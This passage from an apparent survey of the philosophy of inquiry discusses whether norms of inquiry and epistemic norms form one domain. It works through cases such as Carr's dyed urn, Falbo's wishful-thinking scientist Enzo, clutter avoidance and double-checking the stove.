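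A runner who expects to finish a marathon in about four hours learns that the watch he trained with was broken. He now has an epistemic reason to suspend judgment, so not all epistemic reasons are reasons to believe something. In another example, two chemists are puzzled by an experimental result, and a colleague, Jorrie, suggests an elegant explanation. Singer and Aronowitz think both chemists have an epistemic reason to consider it. To show that the reason is not practical, they suppose one chemist works in a different area and has to give a talk the next day, which will go badly if she thinks about Jorrie's idea. If someone asks her before the talk what might explain the result, and she says she has no idea, we can still criticise her. An evidentialist might reply that the fault is in her answer, because she has heard a plausible explanation and so has evidence that there is one.

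The step to calculation is harder to resist. Mahdi and Fred have the same data on whether frogs do better on lily pads or in mud. Both suspend judgment until they have worked out what the data show. Mahdi can do this in his head, but Fred needs a computer. If Mahdi has an epistemic reason to calculate, it seems arbitrary to deny that Fred has one to use the computer. Singer and Aronowitz propose a general principle:

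- Reasons from evidence: if someone knows that an action would help her believe more of what her evidence already supports about certain propositions, without changing what it supports about them, then she has an epistemic reason to do it.

Singer and Aronowitz point out that people with a reason to pursue an end generally have a reason to do what would help them achieve it. Fred's reason does not seem practical either, since it does not depend on what he wants. They also use Feldman's idea that people ought to follow their evidence because of their role as believers. A baker's role gives her reasons to buy ingredients as well as to bake, so a believer's role might also include reasons to do things other than believe.

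Alice's evidence supports beliefs about which further shapes she can reach from the one she is imagining. She knows she would form these beliefs if she could concentrate, and that eating would help her concentrate. The principle therefore implies that she has an epistemic reason to eat.

The principle might seem to give people reasons to do pointless things, such as working out how many brown bears would fit in the room. Singer and Aronowitz reply that it applies only to people who know that an action would help them believe more of what their evidence supports. They also offer to restrict it to propositions about which the person already has some attitude. But the restricted principle may not cover Alice's case. She suspends judgment about whether one can turn a sphere inside out, and her evidence may not yet support an answer. It does support claims about particular shapes, but she has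 not considered those yet. Mahdi is a better example because his data already support an answer to the question about frogs, on which he is suspending judgment. If he is too hungry to calculate, even the restricted principle gives him an epistemic reason to eat.

A traditional epistemologist can still deny that reasons to believe what one's evidence supports give one reasons to take the means to believing it. If the writer of Domínguez's shopping list is tired, she has no orthographic reason to drink coffee, even if it would help her spell. The norms of spelling apply to what she writes and do not require her to produce as much correct spelling as possible. Similarly, an evidentialist can say that Mahdi's attitude ought to fit his evidence without treating well-fitting attitudes as a goal he should promote. Singer and Aronowitz assume that believing more of what one's evidence supports puts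 one in a better epistemic position, which is fairly close to the view they wanted to avoid assuming.

They also allow that such reasons may be weak, and that acting on them may be wrong all things considered. Thorstad already accepts that there are epistemic reasons to inquire, so he could accept that Mahdi has an epistemic reason to eat and still deny that there is a special epistemic sense in which Mahdi ought to.

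### Epistemic duties to wrestle

We might try to get from reasons to duties with a general rule that whenever an activity can promote a value, people have a duty of the corresponding kind to do the activity in the way that best promotes that value. Since inquiry promotes knowledge, people would then have epistemic duties to inquire well.

Thorstad points out that the rule also creates many other duties. If sumo wrestling can promote knowledge, there are epistemic duties to wrestle in whatever way best promotes it. Someone might even have an epistemic duty to eat the less tasty of two sandwiches. Similarly, if inquiry can lead to delicious meals, there are gustatory duties to inquire in whatever way leads to the most delicious ones.

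Thorstad allows that all these duties may exist in some thin sense, but gustatory duties to inquire don't need a theory. If epistemic duties to inquire exist only in that sense, they are no more important than gustatory ones.

Friedman could exclude some of these duties by pointing out that inquirers are trying to find something out, while wrestlers usually are not. If a norm is epistemic only when it guides people towards knowledge they seek in the activity itself, there are no epistemic duties to wrestle. But this condition does not exclude the sandwich norm, because eating helps Alice find out what she wants to know. Fleisher's view is more likely to exclude it, because on that view a norm that promotes knowledge is epistemic only if it is also a rule of an epistemic practice.

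### Four meanings of "epistemic"

Thorstad mentions four ways of understanding "epistemic", and they lead to different verdicts on ZIP and the sandwich norm.

| A norm is epistemic if it... | Is ZIP epistemic? | Is the sandwich norm epistemic? |
|---|---|---|
| promotes something of epistemic value, such as knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| states a condition that beliefs must meet to be knowledge | No | No |
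| governs belief | No | No |
| concerns the handling of information | Usually | Probably not |

Thorstad describes the value-based approach more broadly than the table does, because a norm might also direct people to honour or instantiate a value. The knowledge-based approach also has broader versions. On the narrow version in the table, ZIP is not epistemic, because the diner violated it by eavesdropping but still gained knowledge. If a norm only has to be closely related to knowledge, ZIP may qualify, and the verdict on the sandwich depends on how close the relation has to be.

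Thorstad sets aside the belief-based approach, which would make his view trivially true. Jessie Munton takes an information-based approach, using "epistemic" for flaws that arise from an irrational response to information or from a lack or loss of it. Thorstad sets this approach aside too, because most or all norms of inquiry may be epistemic in this sense.

This approach is the most promising of the four for anyone who wants to classify ZIP as epistemic and the sandwich norm as non-epistemic, because counting windows is a way of getting information and eating is not. But ZIP sometimes requires people to eat, so on this approach it would be epistemic in some applications and not in others.

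Cohen (2016), in *Theorizing about the epistemic*, argues that "epistemic" is largely an undefined technical term, and that this has confused debates about justified belief and gathering evidence. Ordinary English speakers understand the question whether an action is morally justified, but not the question whether a belief is epistemically justified. Cohen therefore asks for a definition that doesn't settle by stipulation the disputes that epistemologists use the word to describe.

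Cohen rejects the obvious definitions of epistemic justification. On one definition, a belief is epistemically justified if holding it serves the goal of having true beliefs. But then, if God promised someone many true beliefs in return for believing whatever a Ouija board spells out, she would be epistemically justified in believing it, which no party to the debate accepts. On another, epistemic justification is the kind that knowledge requires, which would make philosophers who think knowledge does not require justification wrong by definition. Cohen finds it clearer to talk about the kind of rationality that applies only to beliefs, but then it makes no sense to call an action epistemically justified. He thinks none of the definitions he considers for belief would make sense of epistemic obligations to act.

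*What We Talk About When We Talk About Epistemic Justification*, a reply to Cohen, describes him as recommending that epistemologists talk about rationality instead of justification. If we take this advice, we can say that it is clearly rational for Alice to eat the sandwich without deciding which domain her eating it belongs to.

Friedman has no precise definition of "epistemic", but critics who say that ZIP is not epistemic need one too. She cites Cohen on how hard it is to find a suitably narrow definition, and thinks his arguments leave room for broader ones. McGrath (2016), in *Cohen on 'Epistemic'*, replies that the difficulty comes more from words like "justification" and "ought" than from "epistemic", because normativity itself is hard to explain. According to *What Does “Epistemic” Mean?* (2016), the word is ambiguous between "relating to knowledge" and "relating to belief". If so,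 ZIP could be epistemic in the first sense but not the second.

### Dyeing the balls in an urn

Carr argues against zetetic veritism on the grounds that some ways of gaining knowledge are worse for an inquiry than stopping for a sandwich. According to a popular theory of rational belief, beliefs have epistemic value because they are accurate, and rational beliefs are those that best promote accuracy. Zetetic veritism extends this theory to the actions we take in inquiry, so that an inquirer ought to do whatever she can expect will make her future beliefs most accurate.

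In one of Carr's counterexamples, an urn contains an unknown mixture of blue and white balls, and someone wants to know the chance that a randomly drawn ball will be blue. She can watch some draws, with each ball put back afterwards. Or she can pour in dye that turns every ball blue, and then she will know that the chance is 1.

Carr measures inaccuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, one takes the difference between the person's credence (her degree of confidence) and the answer's truth value, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. One then squares these differences and adds them up:

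inaccuracy = sum of (credence − truth value)²

Perfect accuracy gives a score of 0. The figures here are invented, except for the chance of 1. Suppose the inquirer knows that either 30% or 70% of the balls are blue, thinks the two are equally likely, and has time to watch only one draw.

1. Before the draw, her credence in each answer is 0.5, so her inaccuracy is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.
2. If she sees a blue ball, her credence in 70% rises to 0.7 and her credence in 30% falls to 0.3. A white ball has the opposite effect.
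3. Either way, the answer she now favours has a probability of 0.7. If it is true, her inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it is false, her inaccuracy is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98.
4. So if she watches, her expected inaccuracy is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.
5. If she uses the dye, she will be certain of the true answer, so her inaccuracy will be 0.

Watching more draws would bring her expected inaccuracy closer to 0 but never to 0, so zetetic veritism requires her to use the dye. Carr thinks that the norms of inquiry clearly do not require this, even if they permit it. Her explanation is that people can acquire true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and inquiry aims only at discovery. A manuscript version of her paper, *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, includes an everyday example. Someone who wonders whether some dumplings will taste good should taste them, not douse them in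 sweet chili sauce.

Replacing accuracy with knowledge does not help, since the person who uses the dye comes to know the chance. The urn is a more serious problem for the appeal to Promotion than the sandwich, because eating at least helps Alice's inquiry, whereas the dye provides an answer by destroying what the inquirer was trying to find out about. ZIP avoids the problem if fixing the chance does not count as figuring it out. But then Friedman has to explain what figuring something out involves besides coming to know the answer.

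Carr considers an alternative, zetetic observationalism, without endorsing it. On this view, accuracy about a proposition matters to an inquiry only if the inquirer cannot affect the proposition's chance of being true. The inquirer can affect the chance of drawing a blue ball, so accuracy about the draw has no value for her inquiry. Her accuracy about what the chance would be if she only watched does matter. If she uses the dye, her credences about this stay at 0.5, and so does her inaccuracy. If she watches, her expected inaccuracy falls to 0.42, so watching is now the better option.

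Accuracy cannot matter only for beliefs about propositions that people cannot affect. Philosophers who base epistemic norms on accuracy also use it to explain why beliefs should be coherent. If accuracy did not matter for propositions that people can affect, this explanation would not cover beliefs about them. Yet being 90% confident that the next ball will be blue and 90% confident that it will not is irrational, even for someone who can dye the ball. Carr concludes that if observationalism is true, accuracy is valuable in different ways in epistemology and in inquiry, and norms of inquiry are not simply epistemic norms extended to action.

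This would be evidence against the unity thesis, but it depends on a view that Carr does not claim is true. She also allows that better theories of belief and inquiry might unify their norms. Friedman does not have to accept that either set of norms is about maximising accuracy.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

"Epistemic" has many possible meanings. We could use it narrowly, for norms focused on truth, knowledge or evidence, or broadly enough to include instrumental and all-things-considered norms. One might therefore suspect that Friedman and Thorstad are just using the word differently and have nothing to argue about. Thorstad says people often suggest this to him in conversation.

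Thorstad is not sure that the dispute is verbal, but his main reply is that it would matter even if it were. He says that since the mid-1950s the notion of epistemic norms has strongly influenced which questions epistemologists ask and which considerations they treat as relevant. For example, Kristie Dotson argues that prevailing epistemic practices suppress black rage at state-sanctioned violence by making doubts about the official story seem unreasonable. Epistemologists could take this as a reason to revise their theories of rational belief and inquiry, or they could say that effects of this kind cannot count against an epistemic norm and ignore Dotson's criticism even if it is true. In the case of inquiry, Thorstad is inclined to side with Dotson, who thinks that many people have a strong duty to gather evidence about systemic injustice.

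A dispute can be verbal even when the choice of word has important consequences, as it does in Thorstad's example. A better test is whether the two sides still disagree when they stop using the word. Friedman and Thorstad could agree that Alice ought to eat, and that the sandwich will help her find an answer without being evidence for it. They would then disagree about little except whether to call her reason for eating epistemic.

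The dispute about the person counting windows is harder to dismiss. We can ask, without using the word "epistemic", whether her judgment about the passing bus is wrong in the same way as a judgment that goes against her evidence. Friedman's view implies that it is, and traditional epistemologists deny it. We could not settle who is right by defining "epistemic".

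## Unsupported beliefs that help an inquiry, and supported beliefs that do not

Enzo is a scientist who does his best research when he thinks everyone around him likes him. In the past, worrying that colleagues disliked him made him so depressed that he could not work. In his new lab, people have started avoiding him at lunch and stopped chatting with him at the water cooler. He ignores this and, by wishful thinking, comes to believe that everyone considers him the friendliest person there. In fact he is rude and inconsiderate, his colleagues dislike him, and he has overwhelming evidence that they do. But the belief gives him the confidence he needs for his experiments.

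Falbo uses Enzo to argue against the zetetic turn, the claim that all epistemic norms derive from inquiry. If beliefs are rational because they help people answer their questions, Enzo's belief seems rational. She thinks no acceptable theory of epistemic norms can imply that a belief so plainly against the evidence is rational.

Enzo acquires a false belief, which the inquirers in Friedman's examples do not. In Friedman's best-known case, a person counting windows only leaves evidence unused. As Falbo notes, Friedman has also described a boss who ignores strong evidence that his employees don't love him, because finding out would interfere with his inquiry. Friedman says that the boss is not permitted to come to know this. The boss avoids a true belief without acquiring a false one.

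Firth used similar cases in 1980 to argue against epistemic consequentialism, the view that epistemic norms have force to the extent that following them leads to something of epistemic value, such as true belief. Consequentialism seems to let people accept one bad belief in exchange for many good ones. Falbo compares this to killing a healthy patient and using the organs to save five others, which most of us think is wrong even though more people survive.

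### Whether Enzo has inquired badly

One could reply that Enzo's belief will spoil his other inquiries. He may never find out whether he is a good person, or why his romances end after the first date. But Enzo may not care about these questions, and his new confidence may even help him with every question he does care about.

Everyone may also have the general goal of believing the truth, but Falbo answers that this goal can give way to more pressing ones. Darius also wants true beliefs, but Friedman thinks he should not stop counting the windows of the CN Tower to form one about a piece of old gum. It is probably worse to believe something false than to miss a truth, but if we are only weighing gains against losses, enough discoveries in the lab will make up for one false belief about the lunchroom.

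Kelp has a better reply, because he does not weigh the consequences of the belief. On his view, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from an ability to gain knowledge, and wishful thinking is not such an ability. Enzo's belief is therefore as unjustified as a belief about the weather based on a coin toss. Falbo objects that this makes epistemic norms largely independent of the questions people want to answer. She thinks it looks like reliabilism, on which justified beliefs come from reliable processes, and that it no longer supports the reforms that made the zetetic turn exciting. But Kelp's view could be correct even if it does not support those reforms. It still counts every epistemic norm as a norm of inquiry, and it correctly implies that Enzo's belief is unjustified.

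On Steglich-Petersen's theory, epistemic reasons to believe something come from the question it answers. Enzo's evidence makes it very probable that his colleagues dislike him, so he has more reason to believe that they do than that they don't, however important his experiments are. Steglich-Petersen can allow that the experiments' importance gives Enzo some reason to make himself feel liked, but deny that this is an epistemic reason to believe that he is liked. Steglich-Petersen's distinction between wanting an answer and having a reason to find it does not help with this case, because Enzo has good reason to do his research.

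Falbo worries that if reasons of inquiry did not depend on people's goals, epistemology would be too demanding, because it would require people to investigate things they do not care about. But in her survey article she also lists this approach as worth developing, along with one that evaluates inquirers by virtues such as open-mindedness. Enzo, for example, is not open-minded about his colleagues, even if his experiments go well.

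### When only the irrational belief will do

ZIP does not require Enzo's belief, because it requires only necessary means. To keep working, he has to avoid finding out that his colleagues dislike him, but he might manage that by not thinking about them. Nor does ZIP permit every means that would help. So a unity theorist can accept ZIP and still say that Enzo should have protected himself in some other way.

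Del Rio and Miller use cases that lack this way out. Norms of inquiry require someone to adopt a doxastic attitude that is essential to the inquiry, but epistemic norms that are close to platitudes forbid it. They argue that these cases improve on earlier ones, and the conflict is certainly harder to escape. The inquirer cannot find a more acceptable means, because the inquiry depends on that attitude. She also cannot comply with both norms by declining to use a permission, as the person counting windows can, because one norm requires what the other forbids.

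We can construct a simple case of this form. Ines, a psychologist, wants to know what happens to her own memory when she believes, against her evidence, that she has slept well. Her sleep monitor shows that she slept for three hours, and she remembers lying awake. She has learned techniques of self-suggestion that would make her believe she slept for eight. A colleague could not help by secretly changing the monitor's reading, because the belief would then fit her evidence, and she would be answering a different question. With B for "Ines believes that she slept well", the two norms imply:

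- By ZIP: O(B)
- By the norm against believing what one's evidence clearly counts against: O(not-B)

Del Rio and Miller consider several replies and conclude that each either leaves the conflict in place or restricts the permissible inquiries without good reason. The restriction would bar anyone from pursuing a question if answering it requires an irrational belief. This seems somewhat arbitrary, because Ines's question is clear, she has a way of answering it, and nobody would object if a colleague studied the same effect in her.

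Unity theorists could restrict the means instead of the questions:

- Restricted ZIP: whoever wants to figure out Q ought to take the necessary means to figuring out Q, unless they include believing something that her evidence clearly counts against.

Ines may then wonder about her memory as much as she likes, but she is not required to deceive herself. The exception does not affect the person counting windows, because counting does not involve believing anything against the evidence. So Friedman could adopt the restricted norm and keep her argument against the permissions.

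Instrumental norms also normally have such exceptions. Someone who ought to raise money for a hospital is not required to rob a bank, even if nothing else would raise enough. But the prohibition on robbery does not come from its usefulness for raising money. The prohibition on believing against one's evidence likewise needs a source other than its usefulness to Ines, who would learn more about her memory by breaking it.

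Friedman can find a possible reason for the exception in her later account of belief. If believing something means closing a question, Ines closes the question of how she slept, and closes it badly. But the case weakens Friedman's suggestion that people should follow epistemic norms because they are trying to find things out, since Ines is trying to find something out and this norm hinders her.

Another reply is that ZIP and the norm on belief apply to different things. ZIP requires Ines to carry out the self-suggestion, while the resulting belief violates the norm on belief, much as Thorstad separates inquiries from the beliefs they produce. Falbo doubts that we can stop norms of inquiry from applying to beliefs, because having a belief can itself help or hinder an inquiry. Ines's case supports Falbo, since the self-suggestion helps the inquiry only by producing the belief. Even if the two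 norms do apply to different things, Ines cannot carry out the self-suggestion successfully and also avoid the belief. The problem therefore remains unless requirements on an inquiry and on a belief can conflict harmlessly.

Finally, one could deny that the belief is irrational. A unity theorist might say that the norm against believing what one's evidence clearly counts against belongs to CE, the norms epistemologists currently accept, but is not genuine. Or she might say that it is genuine but ZIP outweighs it here. On either view, Ines epistemically ought to believe that she slept for eight hours.

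This is much more radical than denying that the person counting windows may form a belief about a passer-by. If Ines is also wondering whether she is fit to drive, she could now use an epistemically proper belief to conclude that she is. To prevent this, a unity theorist would have to say that Ines may hold the belief for her memory research but may not rely on it elsewhere. That is strange, since we normally think that someone who rationally believes something may use it in her reasoning, so the restricted version of ZIP is more plausible.

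### A working hypothesis in place of a belief

Inquirers often seem to need a belief when something weaker would be enough. In *Rational Hypothesis*, Palmira describes Sophie, a philosopher who thinks there is a meaningful distinction between a priori justification, which roughly does not depend on experience, and a posteriori justification, which does. About as many philosophers disagree with her as agree, and her evidence does not clearly favour either side. If she followed her evidence, she would give no priority to her own view.

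Yet it may be better for everyone if she does. Palmira cites psychological research finding that people reason more efficiently for views they hold than for those they are merely considering, and that groups with real disagreements do better at some tasks than groups in which somebody plays devil's advocate. He also draws on Philip Kitcher's and Michael Strevens's work on how scientists should divide their labour. Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two rival theories, only one of which can be true. To use invented figures, putting all ten on the more promising theory gives a 60% chance of establishing the truth. If one of them moves to the other theory, the chance of success with the first falls to 58%, but the second now has a 10% chance. The total chance of establishing the truth rises to 68%, although the tenth researcher is working on the theory that is less likely to be true.

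Sophie does not have to believe her view to provide these benefits. Palmira thinks Sophie can hold it as a hypothesis, which means leaning towards an answer and using it to direct further inquiry while leaving the question open. This differs from accepting a claim for the sake of argument, which people can choose to do even if they think the claim is false, whereas holding a hypothesis is involuntary and requires leaning towards its truth.

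The norm Palmira proposes for hypotheses does not require evidential support:

- A hypothesis that p is rational if and only if it manifests the best feasible way of forming an attitude to p that promotes the best feasible ways of advancing towards an answer to whether p, or to a suitably related question.

*The rational inquirer* (2025) develops the same idea for disagreements between peers, who may keep their original conclusions as hypotheses. Unity theorists can use it to explain away many apparent conflicts between norms of inquiry and norms of belief. If a researcher has to champion an unproven theory to test it properly, norms of inquiry can require her to hold it as a hypothesis, and the evidential norm on belief does not forbid that.

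But a hypothesis would not help Enzo, who wants to stop worrying about whether his colleagues like him, not to investigate it. A hypothesis would leave the question open, and he would still worry. Nor would a hypothesis answer Ines's question, which is about the effects of believing. The reply works only when a belief helps by directing research into its own subject.

Much also depends on what counts as a "suitably related" question. If whether Enzo is popular counted as suitably related to his experiments, the norm might make wishful hypotheses rational, and Falbo's objection would arise again for hypotheses. Palmira needs the subjects of the questions to be related, since a causal connection between an attitude to one question and success with the other is not enough. With that limit, his norm is a good candidate for being both epistemic and zetetic, but it does not follow that the norms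 on belief are zetetic too.

### Beliefs that answer nobody's question

Giada is reading under a tree when she looks up and comes to believe that a bird has just flown past. She was not wondering about birds and has no use for the information. Her belief is obviously rational, but Falbo thinks a theory based on inquiry cannot easily explain why. She adds that most beliefs are like this one.

Hookway suggested that such beliefs matter because people can use them in later inquiries. Giada might someday ask how birds fly, or tell someone studying them what she saw. But her belief would be just as rational if she had no reason to expect that anyone would ever ask a question to which this bird is relevant. Falbo thinks a simpler explanation is that the belief fits Giada's evidence.

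Suppose Giada had looked up, seen the bird clearly and believed that it was a bat. Neither that belief nor the one she actually formed would have helped or hindered any of her inquiries, yet only the one she actually formed is rational. Usefulness therefore cannot explain the difference. A rule that people may form any well-supported belief that does not get in the way of an inquiry gives the right verdict, but only because it already includes the requirement of support.

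Unity theorists could follow Fleisher and appeal to the usefulness of a general policy. Inquirers usually do better by following their evidence than by first checking whether a belief would be useful. So the norm of following one's evidence might apply even when doing so is useless, as in Giada's case, or harmful, as in Enzo's.

Falbo poses a dilemma for any such view. If some epistemic norms evaluate beliefs independently of the believer's inquiries, then the zetetic turn has not changed much, because these norms closely resemble the traditional ones. If none do, the theory gives the wrong verdicts on Enzo and Giada. She concludes that some epistemic normativity does not come from inquiry. The policy view shows that this does not quite follow. A norm can come from inquiry in the sense that its general usefulness to inquirers justifies it, even though its application to a particular belief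 does not depend on what the believer wants to know. The cases do not settle whether usefulness is what justifies the evidential norm.

### Cluttering the mind

Giada's belief would cause more trouble for traditional epistemologists if useless beliefs were forbidden. Harman wrote that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" when arguing against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Giada, for example, should not waste her limited mind on the belief that a bird or a piano flew past.

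In *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology*, Friedman turned Harman's remark into a precise norm, which Balcerak Jackson and colleagues set out and criticise. A question is junk for someone at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of her interests then. A proposition is junk for her if the question of whether it is true is junk. The norm is:

- Clutter avoidance: if p is junk for someone at a time, she must not believe p at that time.

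This norm might be a test of other norms, so that no norm is genuine if it permits people to believe junk. In that case, no genuine norm on belief depends on evidence alone. Or it might be one norm among others and override evidential norms that conflict with it. Friedman thinks that either way, people's interests help determine what they may believe. If Friedman is right, Giada does something wrong by believing that a bird flew past, and Falbo cannot use Giada's belief as an example of a permissible but useless one.

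But Harman's argument does not require so strong a norm. With B now for "Giada believes that a bird or a piano flew past", we need to distinguish:

- She ought to believe it: O(B)
- She may refrain from believing it: P(not-B)
- She ought not to believe it: O(not-B)

If Giada may refrain from believing some consequence of her beliefs, she is not required to believe every consequence, because permission not to believe something, P(not-B), contradicts a requirement to believe it, O(B). But she may also be permitted to believe it. The fact that she has no reason to form a trivial belief therefore doesn't show that forming it is wrong. Most people have no reason to hum on the way to work, but humming is usually not wrong. The limits of human minds support permission to refrain from trivial beliefs much better than they support a prohibition on forming them.

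Balcerak Jackson and colleagues add that the prohibition is implausible as a norm on either having or forming beliefs. Suppose someone remembers that a burner on her old stove ran hot. She has since moved, so the information no longer serves her interests, but it would be odd to criticise her for having a good memory. Now suppose she forms a new belief. She already believes on good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains her neighbour will take an umbrella to work. While walking the dog, she happens to ask herself whether he will take one. The answer is obvious to her, and accepting it can hardly be wrong just because it doesn't interest her.

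Friedman's side might answer that anyone who asks a question is interested in it. But then asking a question is enough to stop its answer from being junk, however useless the answer is. As Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out, on this reading the norm no longer introduces practical considerations into what people ought to believe about the questions they consider. Giving the norm wide scope does not help much either. The dog walker could then comply by becoming interested in her neighbour's umbrella, but complying with the norm would be an absurd reason to become interested in it.

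They propose that people ought not to ask or consider junk questions. If the dog walker did anything wrong, it was taking up the question, and once she had, she was free to answer it. In another of their examples, someone has to read a book of bird trivia carefully because directions to a hidden sum of money are scattered through it. She will pick up many useless beliefs about birds, and there is nothing wrong with that. But she should not stop reading to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

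They intend even this norm as a recommendation. Someone who ought to arrive ten minutes early for a ten o'clock meeting is not late if she arrives at ten, though the organisers may still criticise her a little. They think that people who ask junk questions can be criticised in a similar way, though they break no strict rule. On this proposal, the limits of human minds affect which questions we should ask, and the evidence can still settle how we should answer them. Giada did not even ask a junk question before she saw the bird, so the proposal gives us no reason to criticise her.

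### Usefulness and the closing of questions

The cases of Enzo and Giada refute the view that each belief's epistemic status depends on how useful it is to the believer's own inquiries. They do not refute the claim that every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry, because a norm of inquiry might tell people how to close a question rather than tell them to do whatever helps them answer their questions. Enzo goes against his evidence when he closes the question of whether his colleagues like him, whereas Giada follows her evidence when she closes her question. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues mention in a note that one of the philosophers who wrote the reply to Friedman on clutter already thinks of epistemic norms as norms for settling questions that arise in a person's thinking.

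For the same reason, cases like Ines's do not refute the unity thesis by themselves. If one domain cannot both require and forbid the same belief, they show that a unity theorist cannot accept both an unrestricted ZIP and an absolute prohibition on believing against the evidence. The theorist can restrict ZIP, as long as she can explain why the prohibition takes priority.

However, the surviving version requires a broader notion of inquiry than the pursuit of an answer. Giada was not pursuing anything when the bird flew past, so a norm on her belief is a norm of inquiry only if taking a stance on a question is enough to make someone subject to such norms. The norm must also apply to Enzo even though following it would ruin his research, so a unity theorist can't justify it to him by saying that it will help him find out what he wants to know. Falbo suggests that epistemologists may not owe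 him that kind of justification, since moral norms also apply to people whose goals they do not serve. Unity theorists can say the same, but then they lose one of Friedman's main reasons for preferring their view.

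## Checking what one already knows

Someone clearly remembers turning off the stove after breakfast and knows that it is off, but she checks the dial before leaving the house. Few people would object to one check. *Checking Again* (Friedman 2019) describes a person who sees that the dial is off, starts to worry a moment later, looks again, and keeps doing this. This wastes time and may be pathological, but Friedman finds it hard to say why it would be an epistemic fault, since each look provides more evidence and more evidence seems better than less.

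If checking even once is a mistake because the person already knows the answer, then what people may inquire into depends on what they know. Some philosophers take this as a sign that knowledge and inquiry belong to one domain.

### The ignorance norm

The ignorance norm forbids inquiring into a question while knowing its answer. With K for "she knows that the stove is off" and I for "she is inquiring into whether it is off", it is:

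O(not-(K and I))

The main argument for the norm is that knowing the answer to a question conflicts with inquiring into it. As Haziza explains, an inquirer treats a question as open, while someone who knows the answer treats it as closed. The norm also explains why it sounds absurd to say "I know the stove is off, but is it off?", since the speaker is admitting to breaking it. Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, adds that we routinely infer ignorance from questions. If someone sincerely asks who the Beatles are, for example, we conclude that they don't know.

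Friedman thinks people break this norm all the time. She once wondered why her colleague Alice had missed a talk, although Alice had told her a month earlier that she would be on leave in Paris. Friedman knew the answer but could not recall it. Avery Archer argues that such cases count against the norm. If people can inquire into what they know only when they cannot recall it, then the norm applies only to people with such memory lapses, and they seem to do nothing wrong by inquiring. Someone who cannot recall where she left her keys, for example, may surely look for them.

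Defenders reply that she breaks the norm but has an excuse, because she reasonably believes that she does not know where the keys are. However, people sometimes check things they are aware of knowing. *Suboptimal Knowledge; or, Groundwork for a Theory of Epistemic Hygiene* retells Falbo's example of Sahar, a drummer who is filling in an audition form. She cannot think of the name of a song she plays all the time, which frustrates her because she knows it, so she looks it up. She does nothing wrong, even though she has no false belief about her own ignorance that could excuse her.

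### Reasons to look again

The person at the stove has not forgotten anything, so her case is a harder test. Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can rationally double-check something while they know it. A genuine double-checker is inquiring, unlike someone who is certain she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure an anxious friend. The genuine double-checker may want something better than the knowledge she has, such as certainty, knowledge that she knows, or less fragile confidence.

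Woodard's opponents can say that the person at the stove loses her knowledge as soon as she starts to wonder. Woodard answers with an example of two students taking an exam. Alysha prepared well and has time to check her answers, while Brad prepared poorly and has no time left to check his. If checking destroyed knowledge, Alysha would know less than Brad during the last ten minutes, just because she was being careful.

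The opponents' reply also makes the ignorance norm less useful. *The doxastic profile of the compulsive re-checker* asks whether someone who goes back to check the stove ten times knows that it is off or keeps losing that knowledge. If she keeps losing it, she never violates the ignorance norm, so the norm cannot explain what is wrong with the tenth check. If she knows throughout, the first check violates the norm as much as the tenth does.

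"I know, but is it off?" may sound absurd for another reason. According to *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry*, Guido Melchior holds that people who are checking something tend to think they do not know it, although he denies that knowing requires checking. If he is right, the sentence sounds odd because people are reluctant to say they know something while they are checking it, even if they do know it.

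Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, considers a different argument against checking what one knows. People may use what they know as a starting point for inquiry, so the person at the door could infer that the stove is off from her knowledge that it is off, and her inquiry would end before she reached the kitchen. Weatherson replies that inquirers sometimes have good reason not to use everything they know. Florian weighs out 24 grams of coffee and wonders whether his excellent scale still works. It would be silly to reason that the scale reads 24 grams, that there are 24 grams on it, and that it is therefore working. He should use his other scale, even if it is worse, because a check should be able to turn out differently if something is wrong. Likewise, the person at the door might have the same memory if she had left the stove on, but she would probably see the dial in a different position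 if she looked.

Weatherson also discusses Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but consults the patient's notes before operating. He thinks she is right to check, partly because surgeons do better if they always do so. But it would be absurd for her to consult the notes for the seventeenth time. Weatherson says that anyone who uses double-checking to argue that knowing something is not always enough to justify acting on it must explain why people should not go on to check a third and fourth time, and he suspects this will be hard.

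Simple arithmetic is enough for the stove case, at least. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the stove is on, which most epistemologists would regard as compatible with knowing that it is off. Someone who looks at a stove that is on fails to notice one time in a hundred, and each look is independent of the others. Each look takes half a minute. Leaving the stove on would be as bad for her as losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

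1. The chance that the stove is on and that she notices at the first look is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. So the first look saves her 9.9 minutes on average.
2. If she sees that the dial is in the off position, the chance that the stove is on falls to about 1 in 100,000.
3. A second look therefore saves her about 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, and takes thirty.

So she should look once and leave. On this account the tenth look is a practical mistake, like driving across town to save a few pence. Friedman's own explanation is epistemic. As Palmira reports it in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, if each look adds evidence, the evidence that the stove is off eventually becomes so strong that it is irrational to keep inquiring. But how strong the evidence must be to make further checking irrational seems to depend on what is at stake. If leaving the stove on would do a hundred times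 as much damage, the second look would be worth the trouble too, even with the same evidence.

### Other norms on asking questions

Most of the proposed replacements for the ignorance norm change the state that rules out inquiry. Friedman has defended a stricter norm, on which one ought not to inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Jeremy Goodman and Ben Holguín propose a more lenient one, which forbids inquiring only while one is sure of the answer. Their norm permits the first look at the stove if the person knows it is off without being sure. But Haziza points out that someone who is sure, without being absolutely certain, may still want to be surer, and it is not obvious why she should be forbidden to check when someone who knows without being sure is allowed to.

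Falbo thinks inquiry aims at epistemic improvement, which includes much besides gaining knowledge. A norm suited to that aim would forbid only inquiries that one can be sure will bring no improvement. It would allow double-checking, but it would forbid very little, since even a tenth look at the stove might make someone slightly more confident.

One can also drop the ignorance norm and still hold that inquiry aims at knowledge. Haziza gives the analogy of a professor who repeats an announcement because she wants everyone to hear it. If everyone heard it the first time, she had already achieved her aim, but she did nothing wrong by repeating it, since she wasn't sure they had. Likewise, the person at the stove may be trying to know whether it is off without being sure that she already knows.

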